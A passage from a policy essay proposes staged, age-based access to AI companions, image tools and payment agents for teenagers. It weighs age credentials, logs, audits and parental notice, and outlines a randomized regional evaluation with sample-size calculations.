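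A girl who opens her first account soon after her fifteenth birthday could therefore talk to fictional characters and edit photographs on the first day. For the next three months, her agent would practise buying cinema tickets in a simulation, which would occasionally include a fake seller to test whether she notices the scam.

The scheme's only step for image generation, at age 15, is its weakest part. It would stop younger teenagers from doing harmless photo editing, while a 15-year-old with bad intentions would face the same filter as an adult. The filter provides most of the protection at every age, so a legislature that trusted it could drop the step.

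The hourly limits end at 17 instead of 18 so that a teenager has a year without them while she probably still lives at home. This responds to the possible rise in crashes at 18 under American driving laws, though nobody knows whether a year is long enough.

The scheme requires parents to take part only in payments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to a federal bill that would prescribe more of what parents do (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). Under the scheme, a teenager whose parents refuse to take part would lose little, since she could still ask the agent to find a ticket and then buy it herself. A larger gap is that the scheme's age stages don't account for how isolated a teenager is.

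### Checking the stages

Staged access depends on services knowing which stage each user is in. Repeated face scans and document uploads would create many sensitive databases, and Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites the data breach at the chat service Discord as an example of this risk. Users could instead reuse a single age credential across services, as with the European Union's age verification app.

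Slides from a January 2026 event held by Stiftung Datenschutz (2026), a German data-protection foundation, describe the EU's age-verification app as open-source software that member states can adapt, starting with five countries. A release planned for early 2026 was to add zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a phone prove its owner is over 15 without revealing anything else about her. The app is a stopgap until the EU's digital identity wallets become widely available.

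The app was quickly hacked, which the law firm King & Spalding calls a cautionary tale. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission promises to preserve privacy but gives little technical detail.

A credential misses anyone who borrows an older sister's phone, and it does nothing on services that never ask for it. It reveals less personal information than separate checks do, but a service that sees a user move from the bracket for 13 and 14 to the one for 15 and 16 learns her birthday to within a few days. EFF objects to California's version because developers who receive a signal that a user is a minor may be liable under other laws, and may block lawful material to be safe.

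California's device signal groups ages 13 to 15 together, so it would have to change to suit the scheme. It is also weakest for chatbots that people open in a browser. For these, Eichen and Leong explain, companies must use the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The draft regulations accept face estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a birthdate that the user types in.

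Provider logs would show whether a service closed at 10 p.m., stopped after two hours and asked for approval before an AI agent made a payment. They record what happened on every account, which no outside test can do. But a company can't count the minors it has mistaken for adults, and its logs cover only its own products. Phones could add up the time spent across apps without sharing the total with any company, though they would miss time spent on a laptop.

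The privacy risk of logs depends on what a regulator asks for. Totals by stage, such as minutes used and payments refused, reveal far less than conversations do. The sale of Character.AI showed that a company's records can remain after its promises have lapsed. California's requirement to keep conversations about serious self-harm for three years will help investigators, but it will also preserve some of the most sensitive records a child can create.

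A regulator could check what a chatbot says by opening accounts as a 14-year-old, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did with ChatGPT, and running the same scripts every month. Because replies vary, a tester could easily miss a violation in a few conversations. If a chatbot breaks a rule in one conversation in 200, a tester has only a 39% chance of seeing it in 100 conversations and needs about 600 for a 95% chance. If teenagers held a million conversations a day with that chatbot, about 5,000 would include a violation.

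Test accounts raise almost no privacy concerns, since no real child is involved. But they would miss a dependency that grows over months, and a company that recognised them could treat them better than real accounts.

Independent auditors can see what testers can't, such as how a company sets its age-prediction threshold or what it knew before a launch. In California a lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. An audit every two years will miss most of the changes made in between. Auditors may also need to read real conversations to judge whether a crisis protocol works. Removing names protects users' privacy only a little, because people describe their schools, friends and families in detail.

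Parents are the only people in this list who might notice a second phone, a new app or a child who has stopped sleeping. Many don't notice, and in Australia parents became less aware of their children's social media use after the age limit began. Monitoring also takes privacy from the teenager, who would lose a great deal of it if her parents could read her chats. For this scheme, it would be enough to show parents her weekly hours, payment requests and alerts about serious danger. California's law sensibly requires a company to tell a child when it is notifying her linked parent of an imminent danger, and forbids it from notifying the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

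None of these checks applies to a model running on a teenager's own computer. Surveys that ask about every AI product, including unregulated ones, are the only practical way to estimate how many teenagers have turned to such models.

### A test that would settle the matter

The best test would be a law that starts the scheme in some regions now and in others three years later. The government would use a lottery to choose which regions start first, whereas the American states that adopted GDL chose their own dates. Companies would apply the scheme according to the home address on the account. Whole regions should start together because a fake nude made by a teenager in one stage can hurt a girl in another, and because teenagers pass on workarounds to their friends.

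The rules should also take effect at different times, for example with the companion rules a year before the agent rules, so that researchers can tell their effects apart. The changeover should be simple too. Senserrick and colleagues recount that Queensland set easier learner requirements for anyone who turned 16 and a half or applied for a first licence in the first six months of the 2007 rules. This created several routes to a licence and complicated an early evaluation in 2009.

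Researchers could get a faster answer by comparing teenagers just before and just after a birthday, as Barnes's team did in Australia. If emergency visits for self-harm jump at 15, when fictional characters and photo editing become available, the new features are probably the cause. Other things also change on birthdays, including the right to a learner permit in Tennessee, so researchers should subtract any jump at the same age in regions that haven't introduced staged access.

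Hospital records would provide far more people close to the threshold than the Australian survey did. California has roughly half a million people of each age, so about 125,000 are within three months of a given birthday on each side. But the younger group gets the same features weeks later, so this comparison can't detect slow harm or displacement.

The researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure and their analysis plan before the scheme starts. If they tested 20 outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the scheme did nothing, on average one would look significant by chance. The main outcome could be hospital treatment for self-harm, whatever the cause, because nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot was responsible. Secondary outcomes could include money lost through AI agents, sexual images reported to schools, and hours spent on AI companions across all services. At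 least one outcome should measure a benefit, such as whether teenagers in distress told anyone, since a scheme that prevented some harm by cutting off support might not be worth having.

Follow-up has to continue past 18. A teenager who is 15 when the scheme starts in the early regions will spend three years in it. A teenager of the same age in a late region will turn 18 just as the scheme arrives there, and will never be in it. Comparing the two groups until 21 would show whether the scheme prevented harm or only delayed it.

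Suppose that 1.6% of the early group and 2.0% of the late group have a serious event in each year from 15 to 17. The scheme then prevents 1.2 events per 100 teenagers, a 20% reduction. If the annual rates from 18 to 20 are 2.3% and 2.0%, the early group has 0.9 extra events per 100 people, which cancels three-quarters of the benefit. A study that stopped at 18 would miss this increase.

### How many teenagers it would take

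Rare outcomes need large samples. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of people in each group who have the outcome. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at 80%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% takes 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.000016, or about 17,300 people per group.

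That assumes the rule changes access for everyone it covers. If some teenagers give a false age and carry on as before, the average effect shrinks and the sample has to grow by much more.

| Share of teenagers whose access really changes | Rate in the staged group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.60% | 17,300 |
| Half | 1.80% | 73,000 |
| Three in ten | 1.88% | 207,000 |

The last row is close to what happened in Australia's first three months, when about seven in ten children with accounts kept one. Weak age checks could therefore make a scheme look useless even if it helped everyone who followed it.

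Randomizing by region increases the required sample further, because people in the same place share schools, doctors and local news. Statisticians multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each region and ρ measures how alike they are. With 10,000 teenagers in each county and a ρ of only 0.001, the required sample rises from 17,300 to about 191,000 per group, or 19 counties. If half of the teenagers evaded the rule, each group would need about 80 counties.

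A survey could not reach those totals, but researchers could reach them with existing hospital records if a state let them link the records to age and county without names. If the scheme began in 2028, that year's 15-year-olds would turn 21 in 2034. The birthday comparison and the agents' payment records could give useful results within a year or two, while teenagers were still using companions similar to those being tested.
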